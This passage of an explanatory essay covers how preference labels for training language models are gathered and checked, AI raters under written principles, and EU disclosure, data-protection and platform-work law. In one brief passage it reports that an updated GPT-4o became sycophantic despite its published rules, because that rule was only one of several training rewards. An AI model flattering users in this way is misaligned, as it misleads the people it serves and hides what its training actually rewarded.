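Suppose the better reply appears on the left half of the time, and two careful raters each pick it 90% of the time. They agree 82% of the time on the same pair (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 50% of the time on unrelated pairs, so each earns an average of 32 cents per question. Two raters who always click on the left agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn nothing.

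But suppose both raters always pick the longer reply, which is equally likely to be on either side. They agree on every shared pair and about half of the unrelated ones, so they earn 50 cents, more than the careful raters. They can do this without conspiring, as long as they have the same habit. Peer prediction may therefore worsen some of the biases in the last section, such as the preference for confident answers.

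Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, doubt that comparing raters with other people is a good way to check preference labels, since people can legitimately prefer different replies. In three of the four public datasets they examined, most comparisons were so close that an expert would need to check 100 to 500 of a rater's labels to judge the rater reliably. They observe that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

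Their alternative is to ask each rater some questions twice and see whether her answers match. In their model, she considers a fraction η of the comparisons properly and tosses a coin for the rest. Her two answers match with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ measures how much her answers waver even when she is paying attention.

Suppose δ is 0.1, a rater labels 1,000 comparisons, and the company repeats 100 of them. A rater who is careful 95% of the time gives the same answer to a repeated comparison 92.75% of the time, while one who is careful 80% of the time does so 86% of the time. If the company pays a bonus for at least 90 matching answers, the first rater has an 89.1% chance of earning it and the second has a 15.6% chance.

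Whether she makes the effort depends on how long it takes. If a careful answer takes two minutes longer than a coin toss, taking care over another 150 comparisons adds five hours of work, worth $75 at $15 an hour. The extra care raises her chance of the bonus by 73.5 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $75 / 0.735, or about $102, to be worth her time. A company that offered $20 would get very little from even a good test, because the bonus would be too small to justify the extra work.

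A rater who is sure to pass or sure to fail a single threshold also has no reason to improve. Liu and colleagues compare what the company gets under different pay rules with what it would get if it could observe each rater's care directly. As the number of repeated questions n grows, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a single bonus and to 1/n with pay that rises with every match. Going from 100 repeats to 400 would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its former size with the single bonus and to 25% with the rising pay.

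Asking raters the same question twice catches those who carelessly answer at random, but it misses consistent biases, which are the bigger problem in a large dataset. A rater who always picks the longer reply will give the same answer both times, and so will a saboteur who always picks the worse one.

### When stronger incentives spoil the data

*Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) argues that relying on money alone can make data worse. It cites a well-known experiment in which preschool children who already liked drawing were promised a reward for it. Their drawings were slightly worse than the other children's, and once the reward stopped, they drew less in their free time. Santy and colleagues think payment gradually displaces any interest raters had in the work in the same way. The company responds with bigger bonuses and tighter controls, and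 raters learn to satisfy the controls as fast as possible, increasingly with the help of AI.

Santy and colleagues cite Wikipedia and Reddit as evidence that people will do careful work without pay. But volunteers there choose their subjects, and few people would probably volunteer to compare answers about payroll tax. Santy and colleagues also cite studies in which higher pay led to more effort, and they would keep small incentives as nudges. Their argument against pay is stronger for piece rates and bonuses than for a decent hourly wage, which doesn't reward any particular shortcut.

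A wage doesn't make the work interesting, though, and boredom seems to have led one of OpenAI's contractors to use AI. Letting raters choose topics they know about might help, and would probably improve their ratings too. Santy and colleagues also suggest collecting data through games.

### AI raters and written principles

AI raters are not paid, so pay rules cannot skew their ratings. In the best-known method, which Anthropic published in 2022 as Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles. A model drafts a reply, criticises it against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten replies. A model then compares pairs of replies and judges which better follows a principle. These judgments serve as the preference labels, and the rest of the training works as in RLHF. The original version used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels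 for helpfulness.

AI raters are now a normal part of training, but they have not replaced people. Although OpenAI rewards models for following its Model Spec, it was still using thousands of contractors in 2026. The companies do not publish what share of their labels comes from AI.

There is a good case for using human and AI raters together. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large set of preference labels that people and models produced together, reports a score of 87% for people working with AI and 81% for people alone. The advantage was greatest on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, where few raters are experts. But the developers also noticed strong biases in different models' labels. A company that replaces its raters with a model exchanges the raters' biases for the model's, some of which the model may have learned from earlier raters.

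Written principles also leave raters a good deal of latitude, though less than they would have without them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares how much latitude human and AI raters have in applying principles. It quotes Anthropic on an earlier project, in which the company largely let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful.

Suppose a user asks whether the poem she has written for her father's funeral is good, and it isn't. The principles of honesty and kindness support different replies. A hundred human raters might split 60 to 40, and the company could see from the labels that its principles didn't settle the matter. If a single model rated the replies instead, it would probably choose the same one nearly every time, and the labels would look unanimous.

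With AI raters, whoever writes the principles and picks the model that applies them decides whose preferences the system learns. The company already had most of this power when it wrote instructions for human raters, but a rater could misread an instruction or quietly refuse to follow it. Users have no more say than before, though if the company publishes the principles, they can read them and complain when a model breaks them.

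OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the updated GPT-4o was sycophantic anyway, because following the Spec was one of several rewards in training. If a company publishes its principles without disclosing how it weights the rewards, readers know what it intends but not what it has trained its model to do.

### The duty to reveal a machine, and the missing duty to reveal a person

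Disclosure could at least let users know who is involved. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the rule applies when the AI communicates with a person directly "rather than through a human intermediary". Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

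The EU postponed much of the Act in 2026, but this duty kept its original date, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (July 20, 2026) settles the content of the guidelines on how to apply the duty, but says they will apply only after formal adoption in every official language.

Article 50 has no matching duty to tell people that a human is involved. The table shows how Article 50 applies to the arrangements that hidden operators work in. The rows on drafts follow Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, in which two lawyers from the firm Stibbe argue that operators count as intermediaries only if they genuinely assess what the software suggests.

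| How the service works | Must it reveal the AI? | Must it reveal the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot answers first, then an operator takes over | Yes | No |
| An operator pastes in the software's drafts unread | Yes | No |
| An operator assesses each draft before sending it | No | No |
| An operator writes everything under a machine's name | No | No |

Facebook's M would have been difficult to classify. A contractor read every draft, so M would have been exempt from the duty if the contractors considered the drafts rather than approving them just to clear the queue. Only the approval logs could settle this, and the provider keeps them.

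The last row describes nate, if the prosecutors are right. Laws against misleading consumers could apply to a service like that, but the American cases against nate and Presto concern what the companies told investors.

### What data-protection law adds

Data-protection law comes closer to a duty to disclose human operators, because it covers who receives a user's data. The main recent ruling followed the failure of a bank, Banco Popular. An EU body, the Single Resolution Board, had collected comments from the bank's shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the auditing firm Deloitte under codes instead of names. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them about this.

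The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) holds that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and depends on whether that organisation can identify them, regardless of whether Deloitte, which received the data, could. Constantin applied this reasoning to Project Lily. If it carries over, OpenAI can't avoid the duty by removing names before contractors read the chats.

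The court's reasoning probably applies to companies too, though with some caution. The court was interpreting a regulation that binds only EU institutions, and it sent the case back to a lower court. But Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) considers the findings relevant to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which binds companies, and Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) identifies the equivalent GDPR clause.

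That clause requires a company to name either the recipients of the data or the categories of recipients. A privacy policy that mentions "service providers" might be enough, though few users would gather from it that a stranger may read what they wrote about their marriage. The clause also doesn't require a company to say how it pays or scores the people who read the data.

One of the changes to the GDPR that the EU has been considering would have made the definition of personal data depend on who holds the data, but Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that the latest compromise text had dropped it.

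Telling users about operators could change what users write, though it would not improve the operators' labels. The Chorus user who had been sending threats stopped after realising that people were reading them. Others might leave out details that a doctor or a model would need, such as an embarrassing symptom. Providers would then lose some data, which gives them a reason to keep the notice vague.

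### Protection for the people who do the work

Better working conditions could improve the labels more directly, for instance by giving raters time to check a drug dose. The EU's Platform Work Directive is the closest thing to a general law on the subject. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that people who work through a digital platform will have the right to get information about the automated systems that manage them, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. The directive also helps determine whether they are really employees.

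Member states had to write these rights into national law by December 2, 2026, and most did not. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that four countries had done so in the end, and that unions warned that other countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

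The directive was written mainly with delivery riders and drivers in mind, but it also covers online work. It could therefore help a rater in Milan who loses her account because software flagged her answers as too fast. She could ask for the reason and have a person review the case. It would do less for a contractor suspected of using AI by a human colleague, since most of these rights concern automated decisions.

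It also applies only to work done in the EU. Asia in Nairobi, Althea in the Philippines and the Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI are not covered, even when the users they serve are European. Their protection depends on local law and on what they can negotiate. Negotiation looks difficult, since even TikTok's moderators in Berlin, backed by a large union, could not get the company to discuss a collective agreement.
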